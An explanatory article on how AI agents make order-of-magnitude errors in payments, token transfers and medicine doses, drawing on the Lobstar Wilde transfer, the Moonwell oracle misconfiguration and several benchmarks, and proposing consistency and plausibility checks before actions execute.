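# Teaching AI agents to check the scale of their actions before acting

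## What is a scale error, and how could an agent check for one?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as write text. It can pay an invoice, place an order or enter a prescription, and many of these actions involve a number. A scale error is an action whose quantity is too large or too small by a factor of about ten or more, such as a payment of 400,000 dollars where the agent meant 300, or a dose in micrograms where the doctor meant milligrams. People make these errors too, but when an agent makes a payment, often nobody looks at the number after the model writes it and before the payment goes through.

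A scale check compares an action's quantity with an expected quantity in the same unit before the action executes. It matters mostly for mutating actions, which change the outside world, because an agent that only reads can usually read again.

### From a request to a tool call

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how a developer gives the model a list of tools, the model writes a structured request to use one, and separate code carries out the operation and returns the result. The request is a tool call, and the values the model fills in, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, are its arguments. The model reads the result and decides what to do next. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) trace this loop of reasoning, acting and observing to a 2023 method called ReAct, and most agents still use it.

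A model's only information about a tool is its schema, which is the developer's description of the inputs the tool accepts. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the example of a weather tool whose "unit" argument must be either celsius or fahrenheit, and it advises developers to explain what every parameter means. If a payment tool has an "amount" field with no explanation, the model has to guess the unit.

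A quantity can change size at four points on this path, the earliest being when the agent reads the request. In *Ethereum Agent*, the software company LambdaClass describes its payment toolkit for agents and warns that an agent might read "send 100" as 100 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, when the user meant 100 dollars. If one ETH costs 3,000 dollars, the agent would send 3,000 times too much. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVM-QuestBench*, tested models on writing blockchain transactions and found that some weaker ones read "15%" of a balance in BNB, another blockchain currency, as 15 BNB, and the transfer went through without an error.

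The agent can then check the unit. Payment software often handles money as whole numbers of a small unit, which varies. The payments company Stripe takes amounts in each currency's minor unit, so a developer enters 1000 to charge 10 US dollars but 10 to charge 10 Japanese yen. An agent that multiplies a yen amount by 100, as it would for dollars, will charge a hundred times too much.

The model can also work out the right figure but write down a different one. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, has a label for cases where the model calls the right tool but with values that differ from those it had just declared. Some of these errors are harmless because they stop the action from going through. In *Intent2Tx*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) show a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, putting the decimal 0.0158… into a field that accepts only whole numbers, which makes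 the transaction impossible to encode, but a whole number with an extra zero would have been accepted.

Lastly, the tool may interpret the argument differently from the model. LambdaClass' toolkit treats "100" as 100 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, while the token's own program would treat it as 100 millionths of a USDC. An agent that has learned to multiply by a million first will request 100 million dollars from the toolkit. The call can also change after the model has written it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, replayed 47,828 commands from real programming sessions and found that one widely used tool altered 12.0% of those carrying code, escape sequences or long text. These were mostly shell commands, so the study is evidence that calls change in transit, but not much evidence about amounts.

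A schema won't necessarily catch a wrong amount. The mode described in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that arguments have the correct type, but 25 and 25,000,000 are both whole numbers. A developer can also write a maximum into the schema, but according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of the company's helper software removes minimums and maximums from the enforced schema and adds them to the field's description. The model can read them there but still exceed them. Some helpers then validate the response against the original limits.

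### Measuring the gap

The size of a scale error needs a measure that treats ten times too much and ten times too little alike. The scale gap does this:

scale gap = | log₁₀ (action's quantity ÷ expected quantity) |

Both quantities must be in the same unit. A gap of 0 means they agree, 1 means they differ by a factor of ten, and 3 means a factor of a thousand. The formula uses a ratio because a difference of 270 dollars is large for a payment of 30 dollars and trivial for a payment of a million. The formula is undefined when either quantity is zero, so a check has to handle zero separately.

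For example, a blockchain program stores and moves digital tokens in whole-number raw units, and a token's decimals set how many raw units make one token. Under Ethereum's published token standard, software divides the raw amount of a token with 8 decimals by 100,000,000 to get the figure a user sees. USDC has 6 decimals, and USDS, another dollar token, has 18. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay 25 tokens.

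| Token's decimals | Raw units in the call | Tokens sent | Scale gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25,000,000 | 25 | 0 | Correct payment |
| 6, but the agent assumes 18 | 25 × 10¹⁸ | 25 trillion | 12 | Fails: no wallet holds that much |
| 18, but the agent assumes 6 | 25,000,000 | 0.000000000025 | 12 | Goes through and pays almost nothing |
| 6, but the agent adds three zeros | 25,000,000,000 | 25,000 | 3 | Goes through if the wallet holds 25,000 |

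The largest error in the table is also one of the safest, because under the Ethereum standard a transfer should fail if the sender's balance is too small. This limit stops many huge mistakes, but not those that fit within the balance. The agent Lobstar Wilde, for example, meant to give away about 300 dollars and sent tokens worth some 400,000, a gap of about 3.1 orders of magnitude. The danger therefore depends on the wallet's balance as much as on the size of the error. An agent with 8 BNB that misreads "5%" as 5 BNB can send 12.5 times the intended 0.4 BNB, whereas misreading "15%" as 15 BNB would make the transfer fail because the amount exceeds the balance.

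The balance limit doesn't catch errors that make a transfer too small, and the standard even requires programs to treat a transfer of zero as normal. These errors put less money at risk, but the agent may well report a bill as paid when it isn't.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes clean failures, in which the software refuses the action and the agent can try again, from silent failures, in which the action takes effect wrongly and raises no error. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that silent failures are fairly common in blockchain work. They ran model-written transactions on a copy of Ethereum and compared the resulting balances with those from the correct transaction, allowing a difference of under 1%. Without worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, produced transactions that ran in 61.8% of cases and had the right effect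 in 54.1%. About one in eight of the transactions that ran therefore had the wrong effect, though wrong amounts are only one possible cause.

It is hard to say how many of an agent's mistakes are scale errors, because researchers mostly record that a value was wrong but not by how much. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) has a category for calls with the right tool and format but the wrong value, which groups wrong dates with wrong amounts. *Agent-Diff* (2026) is more specific and lists "unit confusion", but in the same category as off-by-one errors and bad sorting. The example of an incorrect value in *When Agents Fail* (2026) happens to be a scale error, a learning rate of 10 instead of 0.01, which is off by three orders of magnitude. Agents may make most of their mistakes in values. When *Agent Seer* (2026) had a model generate test scenarios for tools, wrong values were the main fault in 223 of the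 faulty records and wrong types in 31, though no live agent was acting on those scenarios.

### The check, step by step

An agent that wanted to catch the errors in the table could do the following before each payment.

1. State the expected quantity with its unit, from the request and before looking at the argument: 25 tokens.
2. Read the argument as the tool will read it. Here that means finding out whether the tool takes tokens or raw units, and how many decimals this token has.
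3. Convert both quantities to one unit. With 6 decimals, 25,000,000,000 raw units is 25,000 tokens.
4. Compare them. 25,000 against 25 is a gap of 3.
5. Proceed if the gap is near zero. Otherwise recompute the argument from the request, or ask the user if the request itself has two readings.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. The Ethereum standard lets a program report its token's decimals but doesn't require it to, so the agent will sometimes have to find the number elsewhere or stop.

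A short program can do the arithmetic. In EVM-QuestBench, Yang and colleagues use validators that convert the requested amount to raw units and compare it with the amount that moved on a copy of the blockchain. They allow a deviation of 0.1% for transfers and 5% for currency swaps, where the price can shift during the trade. The validators run after the transaction and are given the right answer, whereas an agent has to check beforehand without it. One finding is still relevant to step 4. Across 10,700 attempts, halving or tripling the tolerances changed no model's score, because outputs were either exactly right or badly wrong. If that holds elsewhere, the exact tolerance an agent uses for a plain transfer matters little. This evidence is indirect, because the paper's tally doesn't separate wrong amounts from other failures.

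### Two things to compare with

The expected quantity in step 1 can come from two places, and the choice decides which errors the check can find.

A consistency check compares an action with the stated intent of the agent or the user. It catches the error when an agent means to send 25 tokens but enters 25,000. It can't catch a user's own typing error, because if the user types 2,500 and means 25, sending 2,500 matches the request. Checking against the agent's own intent also misses misreadings. If an agent misreads "send 100" as 100 ETH, its call will match its plan, and only rereading the user's words could reveal the mistake.

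A plausibility check compares the action with what is usual for that kind of action, such as past payments to the same supplier or the normal range for a dose. This check can catch the typing error, since 2,500 stands out if every earlier payment was between 20 and 30. But it can also cause a false alarm, which means stopping or questioning a correct action. For example, a year's rent paid in advance will look like a payment with an extra zero. The check can also miss an error if the normal range is wide. If payments to a supplier normally run from 20 to 500, then 250 in place of 25 looks ordinary.

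Running both checks seems sensible because they tend to miss different errors. A mismatch with the stated intent is a strong reason to stop, whereas an unusual amount that matches the request is more a reason to ask. Ordinary validity checks don't replace either one, since a command to pay 25,000 tokens is valid whether or not the agent intended that amount. Althoubi's verifier for shell commands, for example, catches 95.8% of invalid commands before they run, but by design it has no access to what the agent intended.

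### How a check can fail

Even a well-designed scale check can fail in three ways. The simplest is that the agent never triggers it. An agent that has just made a scale error usually doesn't suspect anything is wrong, so a rule like "check when in doubt" will tend to miss the cases that matter unless the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Checking every mutating action that includes a quantity avoids this problem but causes more delay and more false alarms.

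The agent may also have no expected quantity to compare against. A user who writes "pay them the usual" has given no number, and the agent may have no record of earlier payments. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of unclear instructions in which models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing parameter when they should have asked. If the agent invents its expected quantity in the same way, the action will pass the check whether or not its scale is right.

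A check can fail because it repeats the mistake behind the action. Suppose an agent believes that a 6-decimal token has 18 decimals. It writes 25 tokens as 25 × 10¹⁸ raw units, then checks by dividing by 10¹⁸, gets 25 and proceeds. More reasoning won't necessarily help, since it all follows from the same false belief. Part of the check has to come from a source that doesn't depend on that belief, such as a query to the token's program for its decimals. When building test commands, Althoubi similarly used methods independent of the verifier to confirm which ones were invalid, because otherwise the test would have measured only the verifier's consistency with itself.

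Developers have two main ways to train a habit like this into a model. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example requests with the outputs they want and adjust it until it produces similar outputs. Pan and colleagues did this with up to 28,776 pairs of requests and correct transactions, which gave the model practice at filling in amounts but none at checking them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Either method could plausibly teach an agent to run the check every time, and to ask when it has no expected value. The agent would also have to learn to look up the decimals of any token created after its training ended.

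## How do agents come to send the wrong amount of money?

The evidence consists of one well-documented accident, one piece of faulty code that a model helped to write, and two benchmarks that count wrong amounts together with other mistakes. Only the accident is direct evidence of an agent making a scale error with real money, and it involved a token created a few days earlier.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

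On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash told the agent to make no mistakes and hoped it would turn the money into $1 million. He also gave it an account on X. Strangers then created a token named LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged from it online.

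That weekend, a user asked for 4 SOL, about 310 dollars, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly 310 dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, then sent the user all the tokens it held, about 52.4 million.

It's hard to say what those tokens were worth because few people were trading them. The crypto news site ForkLog valued them at about 250,000 dollars and SolanaFloor at about 441,000. The recipient sold them within fifteen minutes for only about 40,000 dollars, probably because such a large sale pushed the price down. Compared with the 310 dollars requested, the scale gap is 2.9 using ForkLog's valuation, 3.2 using SolanaFloor's, and 2.1 using the sale proceeds. The highest dollar figure is about eleven times the lowest, but even by the lowest, the agent sent more than a hundred times too much.

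### A decimals slip or a lost memory?

Observers first suspected that the agent had mishandled the token's decimals. HodlFM reported this theory from an X user named Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send about 52,400 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. The amounts are consistent with this, because the user had asked for about 310 dollars, and 52,400 tokens were worth between 250 and 440 dollars at the two valuations.

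Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, gave a different explanation. The agent ran on a framework called OpenClaw, which stores the agent's long-term notes in files, separate from the current conversation. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to the files and then summarises the older messages. This time the session broke before this happened, because the agent produced a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's limit of 200 characters. The provider rejected every later request because the faulty message was still in the transcript. Pash tried to trigger the summary by hand, but that also requires a call to the model, so it failed for the same reason.

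He started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these the agent learned that it bought tokens and gave them to beggars, but not that it already owned some 52 million of them. It had never written the balance to a file. When the next beggar appeared, it bought about 300 dollars' worth, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed they all came from the new purchase.

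Pash's explanation seems much more likely, mainly because the agent sent its entire balance, as we would expect if it mistook the balance for the purchase. A decimals error would have matched the balance only by chance, since a larger amount would have failed and a smaller one would have left some tokens behind. If Pash is right, the factor of a thousand is a coincidence, but not a very striking one given how uncertain the token's price was. Pash could also read the agent's logs, whereas outsiders were working from the blockchain and the agent's posts. But he isn't a neutral witness. SolanaFloor notes that some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and fees from the extra trading helped push the agent's wallet above 300,000 dollars by the end of the weekend.

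Pash also writes that he lost the money because of a 200-character limit on a tool name. I think any engineer would call that limit the trigger more than the cause.

The crash erased the agent's memory of its wallet, but the balance was still on the blockchain, and the agent could have checked it before buying. An agent that assumes its memory may be out of date would recover from this crash and from many other ways of losing track of its balance.

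### Which checks would have stopped it

The two explanations call for different checks. The table shows which ones would have caught the error before the transfer.

| Check | If the agent got the decimals wrong | If it mistook its balance for the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Does the wallet hold enough tokens? | Misses it | Misses it |
| Does the amount match what the agent believes it bought? | Catches it, if the agent's plan has the right number | Misses it: both are 52.4 million |
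| Look up the token's decimals and convert again | Catches it | Misses it: the conversion was right |
| Subtract the balance before the purchase from the balance after | Catches it | Catches it |
| Value the tokens at an outside price and compare with 310 dollars | Catches it | Catches it |

The second row checks for consistency with the agent's own intent. On Pash's account, this check would have passed with a gap of zero, because the agent meant to send what it had bought and believed it was doing so. The fourth row works because the subtraction gives the true size of the purchase, which was somewhere between 37,000 and 65,000 tokens depending on the price. Pash draws a similar lesson and recommends checking a balance before and after a transaction.

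A check in dollars would also have caught the error, but only with a price from outside the agent's own reasoning. The agent had spent about 300 dollars and believed it had received 52.4 million tokens. If it had worked out a price from those figures, it would have got about 0.000006 dollars per token, valued the transfer at 300 dollars, and seen nothing wrong. A market quote would have been between 0.005 and 0.008 dollars, roughly a thousand times higher. The quote needn't be very accurate, since even the price the recipient eventually got would have exposed the error.

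The agent also needs to record the expected amount before it acts. After the transfer, Lobstar Wilde posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", although the user had asked for 4 SOL and the agent had just spent about 300 dollars. It may have been joking, but anyone who took the expected amount from that post would calculate a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude instead of about 3.

### Moonwell's missing multiplication

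An outside price can also be wrong. A week before the Lobstar Wilde transfer, the lending platform Moonwell published a price that was too low by a factor of almost 2,000.

Moonwell lends tokens to people who deposit other tokens as collateral. It gets its prices from oracles, which are programs that supply outside data to a blockchain. If a borrower's collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in return, which is known as liquidation. One of the tokens that Moonwell accepts is cbETH, which represents ETH that the exchange Coinbase has locked up to earn rewards. Its dollar price takes one multiplication:

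dollars per cbETH = ETH per cbETH × dollars per ETH ≈ 1.12 × 1,960 ≈ 2,200

On 15 February 2026, Moonwell activated a new oracle configuration that left out the second factor. As a result, the oracle reported a price of about $1.12, according to the company's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. The price was too low by a scale gap of 3.3.

Loans backed by cbETH now looked almost unsecured, and bots began to liquidate them, repaying about a dollar of debt for each cbETH. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth around 2.4 million dollars at the real price. Other users borrowed cbETH against very small deposits. According to Rekt's anonymously written article *Moonwell*, Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit within four minutes. But the liquidations continued because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period, which together took five days. Moonwell was left with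 1.78 million dollars in bad debt. About 181 borrowers had net losses of a further 2.68 million dollars, according to Moonwell's compensation plan, described in The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026).

Two days after the error, the security auditor Pashov blamed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In a post quoted by ForkLog, he wrote that Claude "wrote vulnerable code" and pointed out that the project's records listed the model as a co-author. The records show that Claude worked on the code, but not that it introduced the error. Rekt lists Claude's contributions as a fix to how the code validated numbers, a way to avoid deploying the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import and a test that prices are above zero. None of these is the missing multiplication. Rekt still says that the AI made the error, though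 its list doesn't establish this. It seems clear that Claude didn't flag the error, and neither did GitHub's Copilot, the human reviewers or the 99.1% of voters who approved the change.

Pashov later softened his criticism. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he conceded that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and criticised the project for not testing rigorously enough. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy also criticised the project's tests, none of which checked whether a price was sensible. Ohtamaa also gave Claude the code changes and asked which oracle address was wrong and why. Because his question revealed that there was an error, Claude's answer can't show whether it would have noticed one unprompted.

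The test that prices are above zero checks validity but not scale, so a price of 1.12 passes. A plausibility check with a minimum and a maximum would have caught the error, and probably also an earlier one in the opposite direction. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* describes how, in November 2025, an oracle priced a token called wrsETH at about 1.65 million ETH and an attacker exploited this within 30 seconds. Software that tracks units through code could have found the February error without knowing any prices, since a ratio of cbETH to ETH isn't an amount in dollars.

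Moonwell is only indirect evidence about agents, because no agent chose an amount and sent it, but an agent could easily make an error like this. If a user asked it to send 310 dollars' worth of cbETH and it relied on the faulty oracle, it would send about 277 cbETH, worth around 609,000 dollars. Checking the transfer against the same oracle would miss the error, because the oracle would still value the transfer at 310 dollars. The check therefore has to use a price from a different source than the one used to calculate the amount.

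### How often do models get transactions wrong?

Single accidents can't tell us how common these errors are. The benchmarks come closer, although neither reports a rate for scale errors.

To build Intent2Tx, Pan and colleagues collected 300 days of real Ethereum transactions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each one into a request a user might have typed. This produced 29,921 requests that need one transaction and 1,575 that need several. They tested 16 models on samples of these requests and gave each model an address book of common tokens and services. The address book doesn't list how many decimal places each token uses, so a model has to supply that number from memory.

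The strictest score requires the right contract address and function and an exact match on every parameter. The table compares this score for single transactions with the results of running them on a copy of Ethereum. The researchers ran every test twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with three similar transactions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Worked examples | Strict match | Runs | Has the right effect | Share of those that run with the wrong effect |
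|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 6% | 61.8% | 54.1% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | Three | 39% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 1% | 51.3% | 47.2% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Three | 41% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 1% | 66.2% | 61.6% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three | 42% | 71.3% | 69.2% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0% | 22.1% | 20.8% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three | 19% | 50.5% | 49.2% | 3% |

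No model exceeded 6% on the strict score without examples, or 42% with them. For requests that need several transactions, the best scores were 11% and 32%. These scores understate the models' ability. A currency swap, for instance, includes a deadline to the exact second, which users rarely mention, so a model can fail the strict match even when its swap does what the user wanted.

The last column matters more here because it covers the silent failures. Worked examples reduced their share for all 16 models, from 4–12% of the transactions that ran to 1–6%. This is encouraging, but the examples may have been unrealistically helpful. The researchers chose them mainly by matching contracts and functions, and if they used the correct answer to find the matches, a real agent couldn't do the same. Current models are newer than all of these and probably do better.

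Besides scale errors, the last column includes wrong tokens, recipients and functions, and amounts that are off by only 2%. The test also misses some scale errors. In a swap, for example, the user can set a minimum amount to receive, which protects them against a bad price. If the model sets this minimum a thousand times too low, the swap will usually still go through at the normal price, so the balances will look right even though the user has lost that protection.

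The paper's published examples contain no clear case of a model sending ten times too much. In one, a user asks Claude Opus 4.5 to send 15,107,747.49 SPELL tokens and the model drops the last 0.49. This fails the strict match, but the shortfall is only about three parts in a hundred million. In the same answer, the model correctly converts another amount to raw units, down to the eighteenth decimal place. Another example may contain a tenfold error. The request is for at least 153.71 million tokens, which would be a 27-digit number of raw units if the token has 18 decimals, but the reference answer has 28 digits. The paper doesn't give the token's decimals, so we can't tell whether the reference and the request disagree.

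EVM-QuestBench (Yang and colleagues) tested 20 models on 107 tasks, 62 with a single action and 45 with several. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8,236 out of 10,700 points, the highest total, and the weakest model scored 145. Of all attempts, 18.0% failed to run or had the wrong format, the blockchain rejected 4.6%, and 11.1% scored zero for other reasons, which may include scale errors that triggered no error message.

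The benchmark's scoring can also hide wrong amounts. In the task of sending 15% of a balance, a model gets 30 points if the transaction succeeds and 20 if the recipient is right, so it can earn half marks however wrong the amount is. Misreading "15%" as 15 BNB makes little difference in this test, because each account starts with 100 BNB, and 15% of that is 15 BNB. The benchmark can only detect the mistake if the balance has changed by then, and the error will be close to zero unless the balance has changed a lot. With 1,000 BNB in the account, the same misreading would send a tenth of the right amount.

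Pan and colleagues also tested whether training helps by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on training sets of increasing size and testing it on 1,145 other requests. With more examples, the model generally chose contracts better and filled in parameters more accurately. The strict score was still rising at the largest sizes, though the model made slightly more formatting errors. They then trained it only on common kinds of transaction, such as transfers, swaps and loans, and tested it on rarer ones. It improved on digital collectibles and on vaults, which are pooled investment accounts, but stayed weak or got worse on governance votes and on supplying funds to exchanges. The experiment didn't measure amounts separately, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model trained to fill in correct amounts for transfers will also get them right in kinds of transaction it wasn't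 trained on.

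## Do models get medicine doses wrong, and can they spot a wrong dose?

Hospitals studied scale errors long before AI agents existed, because a tenfold dosing mistake can kill. Researchers have since tested language models on calculating doses and on finding mistakes in someone else's. This evidence is indirect because the models answered questions or commented on prescriptions but didn't order medicine, and none of the studies reports how many wrong doses were off by a factor of ten or more.

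### How a dose ends up ten times too large

A child's dose usually depends on weight, so someone has to calculate it. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who orders the painkiller dipyrone at 10 mg per kilogram for a child weighing 10 kg. The drug comes in a 50 ml bottle with 1.25 g in every 5 ml, and the nurse needs to know how many millilitres to give.

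1. Total dose: 10 kg × 10 mg/kg = 100 mg.
2. Strength: 1.25 g is 1,250 mg, and 1,250 mg ÷ 5 ml = 250 mg/ml.
3. Volume: 100 mg ÷ 250 mg/ml = 0.4 ml.

Each step has its own ways of going wrong.

| Slip | Volume given | Compared with 0.4 ml | Scale gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 mg/kg as the total dose | 0.04 ml | 10 times too little | 1 |
| Multiply by the weight twice | 4 ml | 10 times too much | 1 |
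| Read the order's milligrams as micrograms | 0.0004 ml | 1,000 times too little | 3 |
| Read the label's 1.25 g as 1.25 mg | 400 ml | 1,000 times too much | 3 |
| Read 1.25 g per 5 ml as 1.25 g per ml | 0.08 ml | 5 times too little | 0.7 |
| Enter the 100 mg as 100 ml | 100 ml | 250 times too much | 2.4 |
| Lose the decimal point in 0.4 | 4 ml | 10 times too much | 1 |

The bottle limits the dose, much as a crypto wallet's balance limits a transfer. It holds 50 ml, so nobody can give 400 ml or 100 ml without opening more bottles, and they would probably wonder why they needed to. The 4 ml dose is more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary spoonful of medicine.

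A plausibility check has to account for the child's weight. Those 4 ml contain 1,000 mg, which is 100 mg/kg for this child but about 14 mg/kg for a 70 kg adult. A check that used one range of milligrams for all patients would probably miss the overdose.

People make most of these slips in practice. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit that was preparing dose limits for its infusion pumps. A misplaced decimal point made the rate ten times too high in five of them and ten times too low in one. In another, someone confused a dose in milligrams with a pump rate in millilitres per hour. Adrenaline comes in two strengths that differ by a factor of ten, and *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* warns that swapping the volumes meant for each can be fatal. *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to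 Drug Delivery* reports that nurses who prepared drugs by conventional methods in a simulated resuscitation of a child got 14 of 20 doses wrong. The worst overdose was more than 50 times the prescribed amount.

Tenfold dose errors are uncommon but not extremely rare. Staff at one children's hospital reported 252 of them in five years, or about one for every 1,600 patient-days, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012). Staff caught most of these before they reached the child, but 22 caused harm. The true number may be higher because reporting was voluntary. Almost 30% of the reported errors would have been underdoses, so a check that only looks for doses above a maximum would miss them. Paper orders contributed to many of the errors, and computerised ordering failed to block almost as many.

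*Weight based medication errors in children* (2022), from England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, describes a four-year-old who needed a drug to treat a blood clot. Although the hospital used electronic prescribing, she received ten times the intended dose on five occasions over three days. A scan then showed bleeding in her brain. Mistakes in prescribing, dispensing and giving the drug all contributed. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes*, the clinician had read the correct dose in the reference books. Agents can similarly find the right number and still enter the wrong one in a tool call.

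### Can models calculate a dose?

Good models could already do simple calculations like the one above in 2024. That summer, Levin and colleagues gave nine of them to 101 nurses and to three models that newer ones have since replaced. The nurses averaged 93%. GPT-4o and a Claude model (the paper calls it both 3.0 and 3.5) got all nine right, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B got six.

Nine questions are too few to learn much about rare errors. A model that gets one dose in ten wrong would have a 39% chance of a perfect score. The scoring was also all or nothing, so an answer ten times too large counted the same as one that was slightly off. Each question gave the numbers in a sentence or two, but a real agent would have to find them in a patient's record.

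*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied this harder task using MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient notes, each with a value to calculate, such as kidney function. The benchmark's original scoring accepts any final answer within 5% of the correct one. Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty cases, tightened the tolerance and had a model separately grade the formula, the values taken from the note and the arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

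They also sorted the mistakes into eight types, one of which is unit conversion. Their example is using 134 µmol/L as if it were 134 mg/dL. For creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys, this would be wrong by a factor of about 88. But the category also includes smaller errors, and cases where the model copied the wrong unit from the note count as extraction errors instead. The table gives the number of unit and arithmetic errors for Llama 3.1 8B, another small model.

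| Method | Unit errors | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 204 | 426 |
| Write code to do the calculation | 181 | 91 |
| Look up the formula first | 107 | 318 |
| Look up the formula and write code | 83 | 74 |
| Criticise and revise its own answer | 46 | 101 |

Writing code removed almost four fifths of the arithmetic errors but only about a tenth of the unit errors. This makes sense, because a program will divide by either 1.25 or 1,250 without checking which is in the right unit. Looking up the formula reduced unit errors more, probably because reference sources list the units a formula needs. A model acting as grader produced these counts. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with those of medical experts for several types of error, but published no agreement figures for unit conversion.

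*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further in taking the calculation away from the model. A small model reads the note and fills in a form with each value and its unit, and a program then does the calculation. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each of the 55 calculators in the MedCalc-Bench benchmark, using published rules and testing each program on eight examples. On 1,100 cases from a corrected version of the benchmark, this system got 86.7% right, compared with 69.5% when the same small model did everything itself. A simpler design may be enough, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% in an earlier test with Python as its only tool.

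The system still got 146 cases wrong. In 80 of them, the small model had taken at least one wrong value from the note. In the other 66, the values were right but the program calculated the wrong answer. One program, for example, searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it treated a patient's hydrocortisone as cortisone and gave an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. That difference is too small for a scale check to catch, but the bug would affect every patient taking hydrocortisone. Zhong and colleagues note that dosage calculations remain sensitive to unit conversion, though they count unit mistakes together with rounding, date and formatting problems. Doses are also only one of the seven kinds of calculation in the benchmark.

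### Can models find the mistake in a prescription?

Reviewing a dose takes a different skill from calculating one, because the reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong. Four recent studies tested this skill in different ways.

*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both English and Arabic on 60 cases about children, written by doctors and pharmacists. Thirty cases had no mistake, 12 had a wrong dose, 8 had a wrong frequency and 10 had a wrong drug. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five chatbots, including Kimi, DeepSeek and a small, old version of ChatGPT, on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems.

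The other two studies used material that didn't come from exams. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the records of 277 patients in north-west England, and a clinician judged its findings. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, built a benchmark called DoseBench from 230 questions about taking paracetamol or ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Eight models had to answer yes, no, or that the question didn't give enough information to decide.

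| Study | Problems caught | False alarms | What a tenfold dose would be pooled with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu-Farha and colleagues | 73–97% of mistakes | 20–37% of correct cases | Wrong frequencies and wrong drugs |
| Huang and colleagues | 45–70% of all problems, 45–79% of those with usage and dosage | Left out of the score | Other faults in usage and dosage |
| Normand and colleagues | All 206 patients with a problem | 17% of patients without one | Every kind of prescribing problem |
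| Kousar and colleagues | 40–86% of prohibited doses not approved | 11–78% of permitted doses not approved | Smaller overdoses and doses taken too soon |

None of these results isolates scale errors. Huang and colleagues come closest, with 94 problems of usage and dosage, but they don't say how large the dose errors were. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, found that the best models matched or beat pharmacists on some tasks in RxBench, a larger benchmark. But RxBench groups wrong doses with wrong frequencies and wrong lengths of treatment, so it doesn't isolate scale errors either.

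Many of the mistakes in these tests are much subtler than a misplaced decimal point. In one DoseBench question, someone asks about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved this because the total stays within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose is double the single-dose limit, a scale gap of only 0.3. Models would probably do better on tenfold errors, which break the limits by a wider margin, but these studies can't confirm it.

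False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests, because these tests contain far more mistakes than ordinary prescribing does. Abu-Farha and colleagues got their best English results from Copilot, which caught 29 of 30 mistakes and wrongly flagged 7 of 30 correct cases. If only one prescription in a hundred contained a mistake, a pharmacist using Copilot to check 1,000 prescriptions would, at the same rates, see about 10 real mistakes and 231 false alarms. Busy people learn to click past warnings that are usually false, and Patient Safety Solutions lists overridden alerts among the common reasons that tenfold errors got through.

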